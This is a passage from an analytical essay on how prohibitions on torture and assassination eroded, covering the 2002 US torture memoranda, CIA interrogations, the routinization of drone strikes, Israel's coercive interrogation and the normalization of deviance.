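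The memo misread the health statutes it used to define severe pain. Those statutes list severe pain as one sign that something may be badly wrong, and they do not measure pain by organ failure. A broken wrist can cause severe pain without threatening any organ, and kidneys can fail almost painlessly. Patrick Philbin, the deputy who reviewed the draft, objected that no identifiable level of pain precedes organ failure, so the test gave interrogators no useful guidance.

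The lawyers also defined intent narrowly, arguing that an interrogator who knows severe pain will follow still lacks the required intent if causing pain is not the objective. Philbin worried that this could excuse anyone who hurt a prisoner to get information, which is the first purpose of torture that the treaty lists. The lawyers conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. Michael Chertoff, who headed the department's Criminal Division, said he would not want to defend the argument before a jury.

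They also argued that an honest belief that no lasting harm would result rules out intent to cause mental torture. In July Yoo wrote to the CIA that it could support such a belief by surveying professional literature, consulting experts or drawing on past experience. The CIA then sent a report in which its psychologists said they had found no long-term harm from the harsh techniques used in SERE, a military course that uses mock captivity to teach American personnel to resist interrogation. But a SERE manual told instructors to back off before a trainee developed "learned helplessness". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA's contract psychologists based their interrogations on the theory that helpless prisoners would cooperate. The evidence of safety therefore came from a course whose instructors tried to prevent the helplessness that the interrogators wanted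 to produce.

The treaty left the lawyers room to redefine torture. It separates torture from "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" and requires criminal penalties only for torture, although the two differ mainly in how much the victim suffers. An official who wants to use a forbidden method can therefore give it the milder name instead of defending torture. Yoo and Bybee relied on a 1978 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that British forces' combined use of wall-standing, hooding, noise, and deprivation of sleep and food was inhuman and degrading but not torture. The methods were still unlawful in Europe, because the European Convention on Human Rights forbids both categories, but the American memorandum used the distinction to limit what an interrogator could go to prison for.

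The authors had better support for their view that torture means something extreme. The Senate committee that recommended ratification had called it an extreme practice, and the opinion that replaced theirs kept that view. But they were wrong to set the threshold by a standard that appears in neither the treaty nor the statute.

### Exceptions to a rule without exceptions

The last two parts of the memorandum apply even if a method is torture. In the first of these, the lawyers argued that the president, as commander in chief, has complete discretion over the conduct of war, which includes interrogating the enemy. They concluded that the torture statute "must be construed as not applying" to interrogations under that authority. In their view, Congress could no more regulate such questioning than direct troops on a battlefield.

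The memoranda did not mention *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading Supreme Court case on how the president and Congress share power. They also did not discuss Congress's constitutional powers to make rules for the armed forces and for "Captures on Land and Water", or the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that the memoranda cited no authority for the idea that the framers meant the president's war powers to include torturing prisoners.

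In the second, they argued that an interrogator could plead necessity because torture was a lesser evil than the attack it might prevent. The treaty rules out that defense, but the lawyers argued that Congress must have meant to allow it, because the statute omitted the treaty's clause against exceptional circumstances. Ten pages earlier, they had relied on the treaty's ban to interpret a ruling by Israel's Supreme Court. The court had accepted that interrogators might plead necessity, and the lawyers inferred that it could not have considered the methods before it torture, since the treaty would then have barred the plea. They could reply that American prosecutors apply the statute and not the treaty, but Congress had passed the statute to carry out the treaty, and the government had told the UN in 1999 that no such exception existed.

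Schmidt and Sikkink see a covert validity argument in the memorandum, although earlier research had concluded that the United States never challenged the validity of the torture ban. If a president may set the ban aside in war, the ban is no longer absolute. The administration never made this claim openly, and most of the memorandum looks like a dispute about scope and meaning. In 2006, the administration formed a group of experts to defend its detainee policies abroad, with talking points that affirmed its compliance with the law.

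One objection to their reading is that the memorandum's claim about presidential power may have had no practical effect. When the memorandum became public in 2004, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales called its discussion of that power irrelevant and unnecessary to anything the president had done. A draft from November 2001, before any redefinition, makes it hard to accept his account as complete. In it, CIA lawyers considered a "novel application of the necessity defense" for "officials who tortured to obtain information that saved many lives". They called the conduct torture and looked for an exception. The later, narrow definition made it less likely that officials would need one.

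### Protection in advance

According to John Bellinger, the legal adviser to the National Security Council, the CIA had first asked the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute. Chertoff refused on July 13, 2002. Two days later, Yoo told his colleague that the memorandum would not deal with presidential power or with defenses such as necessity. On July 16 the two met Gonzales at the White House, possibly with the vice president's counsel, David Addington, and the next day they began drafting sections on both.

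The Office of Professional Responsibility inferred that someone at the meeting had probably asked for the additions as an indirect way to give interrogators the immunity Chertoff had refused them. The evidence is circumstantial. Most of Yoo's emails had been deleted, and Addington did not respond to requests for an interview. Philbin recalled that when he advised Yoo to take the new parts out, Yoo replied, "They want it in there." Yoo said that he, Bybee and Philbin had felt something was missing.

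An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can protect interrogators even if no court would accept it. The prosecutors who would have to charge them work for the same department that declared the conduct lawful. A defendant who relied on the opinion can also claim good faith, which is a defense because torture requires specific intent. *How Norms Die* argues that the memoranda gave this protection "however implausible their reasoning". And while an opinion stays secret, no judge or opposing lawyer can test it. Jack Goldsmith, who later headed the office, described its power to interpret criminal law as a power to grant "what is effectively an advance pardon".

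This protection has limits, because a jury may not believe that a defendant honestly relied on absurd advice, and another administration may prosecute. But by 2014, nobody in the CIA or the military had faced criminal punishment for abusing prisoners, apart from a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Parry notes another exception, a CIA contractor convicted of assault over a prisoner's death.

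Bybee defended the memorandum by saying that he was writing for "sophisticated executive branch attorneys" who did not need a primer on the separation of powers. Yoo denied that it gave blanket immunity, saying that its argument from presidential power required an order from the president. He admitted that this requirement is not in the text and suggested that "we might have made it clear orally". The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2004 that the authors had done a lawyer's job and had rightly left morality and policy aside.

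The Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty. David Margolis, the department's senior career lawyer, overruled the finding, attributing the flaws in their work to poor judgment. Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the opinions, did not think they involved misconduct either. But few people, even among Republican appointees, thought the opinions were right. Attorney General Michael Mukasey, who considered the CIA's later opinions sound, called the 2002 memorandum a "slovenly mistake".

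### From the memorandum to the cells

In a second, classified memorandum of August 1, 2002, Bybee (2002) concluded that interrogators who used ten methods on Abu Zubaydah would not have the specific intent to cause severe pain. The approved methods included slamming him against a flexible wall, confining him in a box, depriving him of sleep and waterboarding him. Yoo later told investigators, "I had actually thought that we prohibited waterboarding."

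The CIA had said publicly that it held fewer than 100 people and used the harsh techniques on less than a third of them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted at least 119 prisoners in the agency's records, at least 39 of whom underwent the techniques. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention.

Interrogators exceeded their authorization almost from the start. They used the techniques on at least 17 prisoners without approval from CIA headquarters. Until mid-2004, they routinely kept prisoners naked and manipulated their diet, and they doused several with cold water, although the Justice Department had approved none of this. At a site the committee calls COBALT, which held more than half of the prisoners, untrained officers used methods that were never part of the formal program. In November 2002, a man they had left partly naked and chained to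 a concrete floor died there, apparently of hypothermia. Headquarters declined to discipline an officer involved because it had itself been "motivated to extract any and all operational information" at the time.

Interrogators also applied the approved methods more harshly than the opinions described. CIA records describe the waterboarding of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 11 attacks, as a "series of near drownings". The Justice Department had warned that its conclusions might not hold if the facts changed, but the CIA rarely told the department when they did. Nobody outside the agency checked whether interrogators met the conditions in the opinions.

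Six of the committee's seven Republicans dissented from the study, writing that they had "no doubt" the program had saved lives, KEYT reported. The CIA maintained that the tactics were harsh but necessary, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes the minority's complaint that the study was "not objective". The committee's staff did not interview CIA officials, partly because of a criminal investigation, and used transcripts of earlier interviews. These criticisms bear more on the study's finding that the techniques did not work than on its counts of prisoners and unauthorized interrogations, which come from the CIA's own records.

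*How Norms Die* reports that the Defense Department adopted the CIA's techniques at Guantánamo, and that military intelligence officers who transferred from there took them to Iraq and Abu Ghraib. In March 2003 Yoo sent the Pentagon's general counsel a memorandum that repeated the reasoning of 2002. Goldsmith feared that the military would treat it as a "blank check" for methods that nobody had reviewed. The administration called Abu Ghraib an aberration, and no opinion authorized everything that soldiers did there. But Parry points out that while public debate mostly concerned a captive who knows where a bomb is about to explode, the memoranda already covered people whom officials merely suspected of knowing something about past or future terrorism.

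### Those who objected

FBI agents reached Abu Zubaydah before the CIA's interrogators did. By building rapport with him, they learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had planned the September 11 attacks. The CIA then took over and began using methods that one agent called "borderline torture", apparently before any lawyer had approved them. FBI headquarters ordered its agents not to take part and to come home. At the July 13 meeting Daniel Levin, speaking for the FBI, said the bureau would not join such interrogations even if lawyers found them legal, and would not take part in further discussions.

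The FBI still treated the norm as a filter of the kind Kutz describes, which rules out an option whatever the lawyers think of it. But its refusal removed the most experienced interrogators from the program and left the questioning to people who did not share their inhibition. The CIA later refused the FBI director's requests for access to its prisoners.

Kutz reports that the policy also caused direct conflict with members of the military, who thought the ban protected American prisoners as well as their own integrity. Military lawyers could call Yoo's 2003 memorandum wrong but could not overrule it, because opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel bind the Pentagon too. The Defense Department did keep some distance from the CIA's program. It declined to give the agency's prisoners medical care, and from early 2005 it resisted taking them into military custody.

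Senior officials who might have objected often did not know enough to do so. On White House instructions, the secretaries of state and defense heard no details of the program until September 2003. A CIA email from that July records White House concern that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was going on. Within the CIA, interrogators, psychologists and medical staff questioned the techniques, but managers regularly overrode them. Supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing.

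### A new definition and the same methods

The 2002 memorandum leaked in June 2004, shortly after the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared, and the Justice Department withdrew it. Levin, by then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). He opened it by calling torture "abhorrent". He rejected the organ-failure standard and held that severe physical suffering can be torture even without severe pain. He dropped the parts on presidential power and defenses as "unnecessary", without saying that they were wrong.

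Levin added in a footnote that the office had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different". The office had changed the definition but still considered every method approved under the old one lawful. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, Levin's successor, found the CIA's techniques lawful singly and in combination, and wrote another opinion for the agency in July 2007.

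The program did shrink. The CIA suspended the techniques in mid-2004 and again in late 2005 and 2006, and it took in only six more prisoners after 2004. It last used the techniques on November 8, 2007, almost three years after the government publicly repudiated the definition of torture that first allowed them.

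## From exception to routine: drone strikes and coercive interrogation

A legal argument can make a forbidden act possible without making it common. American lawyers had worked out the case for killing terrorists by 1989, and the government hardly used it for twelve years. After September 2001 the CIA turned that permission into a line of work. Routinization is the process by which an exceptional act becomes a standing procedure with staff, forms and delegated approval. It consists of five changes, which may overlap or come in another order:

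1. A standing authority replaces permission for each case.
2. Approval moves down the hierarchy.
3. A unit with its own staff and budget takes over the work.
4. The criteria for acting widen.
5. Officials count results more than they deliberate about cases.

Most of these changes remove a point at which a senior official would have had to ask whether the rule allows the act. A president who signs a general authority, instead of approving each killing, has to consider the assassination ban only once rather than every time, and officers acting under that authority can treat the question as settled.

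### A standing authority to kill

Clinton had authorized one operation at a time. On September 15, 2001, at Camp David, CIA director George Tenet proposed that the agency hunt and kill members of al-Qaeda and associated forces anywhere in the world. John Rizzo, a CIA lawyer who helped draft the proposal, said he had "never seen a presidential authorization as far-reaching and as aggressive in scope". The agency drew up a list of about two dozen terrorist leaders, the standing hit list that Clinton's advisers had feared. Tenet then asked for permission to add names without returning to the president, and Banka and Quinn report that he got it.

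Nobody repealed the assassination ban, but Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, recalled that a further order in early 2002 loosened it, on the grounds that "it's not an assassination, it's war". Robert Grenier, who later ran the CIA's counterterrorism work, said the agency would have called some of these activities assassination before September 11, but "now we are simply exercising our sovereign right of self-defense".

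The CIA carried out the first drone strike away from a conventional battlefield on November 3, 2002, when it fired a missile at a car in Yemen and killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda figure, and five other people. Senior CIA and military officials approved the strike under delegated powers, and nobody asked the president to authorize it.

Very few such strikes followed over the next several years. The next one, in June 2004, killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed in Pakistan. By then the CIA had broad authority, a working weapon and a target list, so those alone were not enough to make strikes routine.

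### How the strikes multiplied

The government published no figures at the time, so the yearly counts come from outsiders who collected press reports and other accounts. The Long War Journal (2009), an American website that follows the wars against jihadist groups, found ten strikes in Pakistan from 2004 through 2007. Its *US air campaign in Pakistan heats up* (2010) gives totals for 2008 and 2009. The 2010 figure below comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017).

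| Year | Strikes in Pakistan | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | Long War Journal |
| 2005 | 1 | Long War Journal |
| 2006 | 3 | Long War Journal |
| 2007 | 5 | Long War Journal |
| 2008 | 36 | Long War Journal |
| 2009 | 53 | Long War Journal |
| 2010 | 128 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

Organizations that count US drone strikes reach similar totals but agree much less about who died. The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 122 strikes in 2010, according to the Express Tribune's *At least 1,623 militants killed in US drone strikes*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan* gives a range of 755 to 1,108 deaths for that year, including 89 to 197 civilians.

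The increase began under Bush. Of the 36 strikes in 2008, 28 came between August and December, before Obama took office. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote that Obama oversaw more strikes in his first year than Bush had in his whole presidency, and Banka and Quinn repeat the claim. It is true only for Pakistan. Airwars' *The Bush Years*, which carries the Bureau's data, lists 51 strikes there under Bush, and Airwars' *Pakistan* lists 52 between Obama's inauguration and the end of 2009. Over each president's two terms, there were 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama and 57 under Bush. But the growth did not depend on either man's outlook, since it began under Bush and continued under a successor from the other party who had campaigned against much of the war on terror. On Obama's third day in office, a strike hit the wrong target. He had a tense exchange with the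 CIA's director about how the agency vetted its targets, but the program continued.

The CIA's Counterterrorism Center also grew, from 300 employees before September 11 to about 2,000 eventually. The journalist Mark Mazzetti estimates that more than half of the people who joined the agency after the attacks worked only on manhunts and targeted killing. The CIA asked for and received more armed drones and larger strike zones in Pakistan. The military's Joint Special Operations Command ran a separate program with its own list, according to MERIP, a research organization on the Middle East.

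Elliot Ackerman, a CIA officer during the Obama years, wrote that the killing itself bothered his colleagues less than doing, on a large scale, something "we'd sworn not to". Most of them felt they were violating Reagan's order banning assassination, although the agency's lawyers had explained why they were not. Their discomfort had no effect on operations, because a procedure with delegated approval can continue even if some participants have doubts, as long as each one does a share of the work.

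### Wider criteria and the count of the dead

The original list named leaders. By Obama's first term, the CIA was also carrying out signature strikes, which targeted people for their pattern of behavior without knowing who they were. Banka and Quinn exclude these strikes from their definition of targeted killing, which requires an identified person. They admit that the published totals include both kinds of strike and that outsiders can seldom separate them. The counts above therefore measure the growth of the drone program, but only roughly the growth of targeted killing, the practice that most resembles assassination.

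The government also widened the set of enemies it could target. A week after September 11, Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks. By 2016 the government was using that authorization to justify strikes on al-Shabaab, a Somali group that had not existed when Congress voted. Officials also loosened the definition of an imminent threat. In a paper that became public in 2013, the Justice Department stated that imminence did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

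It is harder to establish that counting replaced deliberation. Bush reportedly kept a scorecard of al-Qaeda leaders and crossed them out as they died. Under Obama, however, more than a hundred officials helped vet names for a database that held each candidate's biography, locations and associates. For named targets, then, the routine added deliberation about whom to kill, but officials already assumed that such killing was permissible. The claim fits signature strikes better, because officials could not weigh the case against a man they had not identified.

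Officials also had to decide how to classify the dead. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the government in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), which used the opposite presumption and counted people as non-combatants when the evidence could not settle their status. Both accounts could be accurate for their own dates, since the *Summary* notes that the review process had "evolved over time". If the earlier report is right, the program's managers for some years received casualty figures that understated the harm to civilians.

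### Why drones made each decision easier

Earlier presidents who considered killing someone abroad faced delay, danger to Americans and a fair chance of failure. Banka and Quinn describe how a surveillance drone found Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 1999. The Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike, but he left before it was ready. An armed drone could both watch and shoot, without putting a pilot at risk. After an early strike, Bush asked why the CIA flew only one Predator at a time, when "we ought to have fifty of these things".

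Drone strikes reduced political risk as well as physical risk. Governments often have to admit to secret operations because Americans have been killed or captured, and drone strikes avoided both. The drones' precision also gave officials a real, if overstated, answer to concerns about civilian deaths. Banka and Quinn think the government would probably have killed terrorists even without drones, since it was already preparing special forces and contractors to do so. But they argue that drones gave officials a reason to prefer a permissive reading of the rules.

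Prisoners, meanwhile, had become harder to hold. Obama had banned the CIA's harsh interrogation methods on his second full day in office, Guantánamo had received its last new detainee in 2008, and Congress had made it difficult to move anyone out. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, argued that the lack of a detention policy "creates a heightened incentive to kill people". Rizzo said the new administration never announced that it would kill people because it couldn't interrogate them, "but the implication was unmistakable". On this account, restoring the restraint on torture added to the pressure on the restraint on assassination.

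John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, rejected the suggestion, saying the government had an "unqualified preference" for capture and killed only when capture was not feasible. He also conceded that American forces had very rarely captured anyone on their own outside places like Afghanistan, which he attributed to remote terrain, the risk to soldiers and civilians, and the work of allied governments. His explanation may well be true of each case, but feasibility is a judgment, and the officials making it had a drone available and no good place to hold a prisoner.

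### The government's case

The Obama administration first defended the strikes at any length in March 2010, in a speech by Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. In the State Department's *The Obama Administration and International Law*, Koh says that the United States is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, that it may also act in self-defense, and that Congress has authorized the force it uses. He then answers four objections. He defends targeting particular leaders on the grounds that members of an enemy armed group are lawful targets and that singling them out spares other people. He defends the use of drones on the grounds that the law of war governs how a weapon is used and does not forbid advanced ones. He tells critics who called the strikes extrajudicial killings that a state at war owes its targets no legal process. He also argues that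 the strikes do not violate the assassination ban, because a precise attack on an enemy leader in war or self-defense is lawful "and hence does not constitute 'assassination'". Hays Parks had given the same definition in 1989.

Two years later, Brennan (2012) went further in *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*. He said outright that "the United States Government conducts targeted strikes against specific al-Qa'ida terrorists", and defended the strikes as legal, ethical and wise. Following the law of war, he argued that they were ethical because the targets had military value, drones made it easier than any alternative to distinguish those targets from civilians, and the expected harm to bystanders was small compared with the gain. He called the strikes wise because invading armies caused more deaths and drew recruits to the enemy.

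He also described how officials chose targets. A candidate had to be a lawful target and pose a significant threat, for example as an operational leader, someone training for an attack, or someone with rare skills that a plot required; past crimes were not enough. Officials needed high confidence in the target's identity and, except in the rarest circumstances, high confidence that no civilian would be hurt. He said they had turned down some proposals on these grounds.

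This is a serious argument, and most of it follows if the United States really was at war with al-Qaeda everywhere. Few other governments accepted that premise. Michael Hayden, who had directed the CIA under Bush, said that none agreed with the American legal rationale "except for Afghanistan and maybe Israel". The standards also all concern a known individual. The speech does not mention signature strikes, which target people whose identities are unknown, so a test of identity could not apply to them.

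### Quasi-secrecy

By the time Brennan spoke, newspapers had been reporting on the strikes for almost ten years. The ACLU's *Further Reflections About John Brennan's Targeted Killing Speech* (2012) welcomed the admission for narrowing "a pretty absurd gap" between what officials acknowledged and what any informed person knew. Banka and Quinn call this gap quasi-secrecy and describe how it can make a forbidden practice normal in four stages.

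In the first, the executive changes its policy in secret, as Bush did in September 2001. In the second, credible reports appear and officials refuse to confirm or deny them. The Bush administration almost always refused. The exception came just after the Yemen strike, when Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, praised it on CNN. This angered Yemen's government, which had agreed to claim responsibility itself.

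In the third stage, officials leak favorable information while keeping the program formally secret. Robert Gibbs, Obama's first press secretary, was ordered not to acknowledge that it existed. Yet David Ignatius of the Washington Post found the White House willing to discuss it with him when his article would stress the program's precision. In the fourth stage, if opposition has stayed weak, the executive admits the practice and releases selected facts. This stage ran from the speeches of 2012 to the publication of official casualty figures in July 2016.

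Secrecy helped the government by keeping operational facts out of any official record that critics could use, and by sparing officials from having to explain in public how far the president's power to kill extended. Leaks, meanwhile, let people get used to the strikes. In Banka and Quinn's account, the government never presented the policy as a proposal that the country had to decide on. Officials said for years that they could not discuss it, and by the time they could, the public was already familiar with it.

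Banka and Quinn offer the 2016 release as evidence. The ODNI figures covered seven years and listed 473 strikes, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same period, about six times as many. The release caused little controversy, even though it was a government admission and differed so widely from the best-known independent count. Banka and Quinn suggest that most people did not realize the information was new, because they had heard about drones for so long that they assumed officials had published the facts, and Congress or the courts had debated the principle, years before.

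A simpler explanation is that Americans approved of the strikes. A Washington Post poll in 2012 found 83 percent support for Obama's policy, and Gallup found 65 percent in favor of such strikes a year later. People who support a policy have little reason to protest when the government publishes figures about it. Banka and Quinn would answer that quasi-secrecy helped produce this support, but a single case cannot show how much support would have existed without it. In *One Decade of Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, Zenko (2014) complained that the government had never adequately described or justified such a long campaign, and added that the vast majority of citizens and congressional overseers seemed content with that.

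Banka and Quinn claim only that quasi-secrecy, the mixture of silence and disclosure, worked in this case and that a later government could adopt it on purpose. They do not argue that it always works or is necessary for making a practice acceptable, and they do not think either administration planned it from the start. It came from several pressures, including the demands of the Pakistani and Yemeni governments, the protection of operational details, the wish for credit, and perhaps some sincere belief in openness.

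Lester and Lacquement (2019), both at the US Army War College, object in *Article Review 117* that the evidence does not establish any intention behind the secrecy, since such operations may simply have required it. Banka and Quinn say much the same, so this does not count against them. The reviewers' other criticisms are stronger. They suggest that new technology and a congressional authorization for war explain the change without any theory about secrecy, and that a ban meant for peacetime may not have been a well-established norm. The sequence of events gives these criticisms some support. The strikes became frequent when the CIA had the drones and the war in Afghanistan was getting worse, after seven years of secrecy with only a handful of strikes. Quasi-secrecy better explains why nobody stopped the program than why it grew.

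### "Moderate physical pressure" in Israel

In Israel, routine coercive interrogation grew out of an attempt at reform. In 1987 the government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, after two scandals involving the General Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency also known as Shin Bet. In one, an army officer named Izzat Nafsu had gone to prison for treason based on a confession that interrogators had forced from him. The Landau Commission found that since 1971 the agency's interrogators had been using physical pressure on suspects and lying about it in court.

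The commission condemned the lying but concluded that interrogators could use psychological pressure and, where that failed, "a moderate measure of physical pressure", which must never amount to torture. It based this on the defense of necessity in Israeli criminal law, the same lesser-evil defense that American lawyers would offer interrogators in 2002. But the commission did not require the danger to be immediate, reasoning that the need to act was the same whether a bomb would explode in five minutes or in five days. It set out the permitted methods in a secret annex, and a committee of ministers was to review them.

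The purpose was to replace a hidden practice with a supervised one. In effect, a defense that a court might grant to one person after an emergency became instructions to an agency for future cases. Once the danger no longer had to be immediate, almost any member of a violent organization might know something that would eventually save a life.

The limits loosened further after a wave of suicide bombings in 1994. The ministerial committee gave interrogators special permission to use harsher methods for a few months, then kept renewing it. In 1995, after a Palestinian prisoner, Abd al-Samad Harizat, died from violent shaking, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said interrogators had used the method on about 8,000 detainees.

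*Routine Torture* (1998), by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, gives the best-known estimate of the overall scale. B'Tselem calculated that the agency interrogated between 1,000 and 1,500 Palestinians a year and used methods amounting to torture on about 85 percent of them, or at least 850 people. The methods included shaking, hooding, loud music, sleep deprivation, and long periods tied in painful positions. B'Tselem was a critic of the policy and based its estimate on testimony and official statements, and the government denied that the methods were torture. Even if the true share was half as large, the agency was not reserving these methods for captives who knew of a bomb about to explode.

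On September 6, 1999, nine judges of the Supreme Court ruled in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* that the agency had no legal authority to use these methods. Chief Justice Aharon Barak reasoned that necessity could excuse one person's unplanned response to an emergency, which a court would consider afterward, but could not authorize a government to write general rules for such responses in advance. An interrogator prosecuted for using force might still plead necessity, and the attorney general could decide beforehand in what circumstances not to prosecute. Parliament would have to pass a law to give interrogators the power to use force.

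The judgment was aimed at the routine use of physical pressure, and it had a large effect. Parliament never passed a law authorizing such pressure, and the methods stopped being the ordinary treatment of Palestinian suspects. But the court had left an opening for necessity, and officials soon created procedures for using it. Within weeks the attorney general issued guidelines on when he might decline to prosecute. The agency went on using force in what it called necessity interrogations, which senior officers approved. It acknowledged using exceptional methods on 90 people between the judgment and the middle of 2002, a period that included the worst of the second Palestinian uprising. That is far below B'Tselem's earlier figure, though the two are not strictly comparable because the agency was counting its own exceptions. The Public Committee Against Torture, which had brought the case, has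 since recorded more than a thousand complaints against interrogators, none of which has led to an indictment. In 2018 the Supreme Court declined to order a criminal investigation into one of these complaints.

### Normalization of deviance

In both countries someone at the top decided to permit what people had thought the rule forbade. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a restraint that weakened without any such decision. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold and let burning gas escape. A presidential commission criticized managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters. Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

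Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she reports that she changed her view after reading the documents. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, calculated that the ring could lose more material than this and still seal, noted that there was a second ring behind it, and classed the risk as acceptable. They repeated these steps when later flights came back with damage, and became willing to accept more of it. Every safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for waiting until it was warmer, but their data did not meet NASA's usual standard of proof, and their own managers overruled them.

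Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. The engineers and managers followed NASA's rules for such problems, recording the damage, presenting it at formal reviews and signing the required papers. They had stopped seeing the deviance years before the accident made it visible to outsiders.

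People who deliberately bend a rule know what it is generally taken to mean and want to act otherwise. They tend to leave evidence of that knowledge, such as a request for legal cover, a search for milder words or an order to keep quiet. The CIA's lawyers in 2001 and the Shin Bet interrogators who lied in court are examples. The shuttle engineers, by contrast, hid nothing because they did not think they had anything to hide. The threat of punishment may stop someone who knows that a rule is being broken, but it does little to stop people who sincerely believe they are following it.

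A government may bend a rule on purpose, and the people who carry out the new policy may then drift well beyond what it first allowed, reassured by each case that seems to go well. In the 1999 case, the Israeli government argued that shaking very rarely endangered life, based on the many prisoners who had survived it. American officials were similarly reassured by the record of strikes without reported civilian deaths, but the reliability of that record depended on how they classified the dead. In September 2016, an American strike in Galkayo, Somalia, killed 22 soldiers and civilians, according to local officials. The US military's Africa Command told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that reports of non-combatant deaths were wrong. People in the city protested, the Pentagon investigated, and Africa Command concluded that the strike had killed no members of al-Shabaab. The dead included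 ten members of a local militia reportedly allied with the United States.

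## How one permitted case supports the next

A past act or opinion becomes a precedent when later actors use it as a reason to permit a further act. Precedent extends permission to new kinds of cases, whereas routine makes already permitted acts more frequent. The 1986 Libya raid became a precedent, as did Abraham Sofaer's argument that a head of state at a military target has no immunity. In 1990 officials could plan a strike on Iraq's leaders but could not discuss it publicly, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney fired the Air Force chief of staff for admitting that they were a target. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Iraqi command posts where Saddam Hussein might be. Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, later denied that this was assassination but admitted that the Air Force had targeted every place where Saddam was likely to be. Just Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the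 Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* traces the argument through Clinton's 1998 missile strikes on al-Qaeda to a 2003 bombing that again missed Saddam.

### What an earlier case leaves behind

An earlier case can leave behind a legal opinion that government lawyers consult in later ones, because the one-sentence text of the assassination ban is seldom much use for a new question. Washington Monthly's *Amid War in Mideast, Lingering Questions Over Killing Iran's Leader* (2026) describes the Parks memorandum of 1989 as the closest thing the government has to a formal definition of assassination. In the same period, after the failed coup against Manuel Noriega, William Barr's Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion on how far the CIA could help coup plotters. Six Justice Department lawyers and four from the CIA reviewed the files back to the Ford administration. According to the CIA's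 general counsel, the agency could help plotters even if it knew they would use whatever force they needed, and had to stop only if it learned of an explicit intention to assassinate.

The limits in a judicial opinion tend to get lost as people reuse it. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives the example of a Supreme Court ruling that police need no warrant to collect the telephone numbers a person dials. The Court gave three reasons: the numbers reveal little, callers know that the phone company records them, and nobody can expect privacy in information handed to a third party. Twenty years later, people cited the ruling in a debate about tracking Internet use, but they no longer mentioned the point about what callers know, which did not fit the Internet.

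An earlier case can also leave behind an organization. Volokh points out that when a legislature creates a new bureaucracy, it also creates employees with a stake in its growth. A first step can also make the next one easier, as a gun register would make confiscation easier because the police would know which houses to search. The CIA after 2001 shows both effects. Its Counterterrorism Center grew several times over and asked for more drones. The evidence that earlier steps made later ones easier is stronger. By February 2026 the CIA had been tracking the movements of Iran's supreme leader for months, and experts told NPR, in a report carried by WEMU (2026), that such capabilities make it increasingly easy to kill foreign leaders.

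One permitted case also supports the next when people who could have objected stay silent. Volokh argues that people with little time for politics reasonably treat an existing law as evidence that the thinking behind it is sound. He adds that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. Silence can also matter in American constitutional law. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the *Youngstown* case of 1952 that a long executive practice which Congress knows about and never questions can help show what powers a president has. Congress did ask questions after the Libya raid. Representative Norman Dicks asked how bombing Muammar Gaddafi's living quarters could be anything but an attempt to assassinate him, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that "living quarters" was a loose term. The critics writing in Just Security call Congress "shamefully silent" about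 the killing of Iran's leader forty years later.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person may find appealing, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. For a restraint on killing, the argument runs as follows:

1. Officials want to permit case A, which has good reasons in its favor but which people had thought the rule forbade.
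2. Permitting A will change the conditions under which later officials consider case B, by altering what people believe, what B costs or who has influence.
3. Some of those officials will then permit B, although they would have refused it if A had never happened.
4. B is bad enough that the added risk of it outweighs the good that A does.

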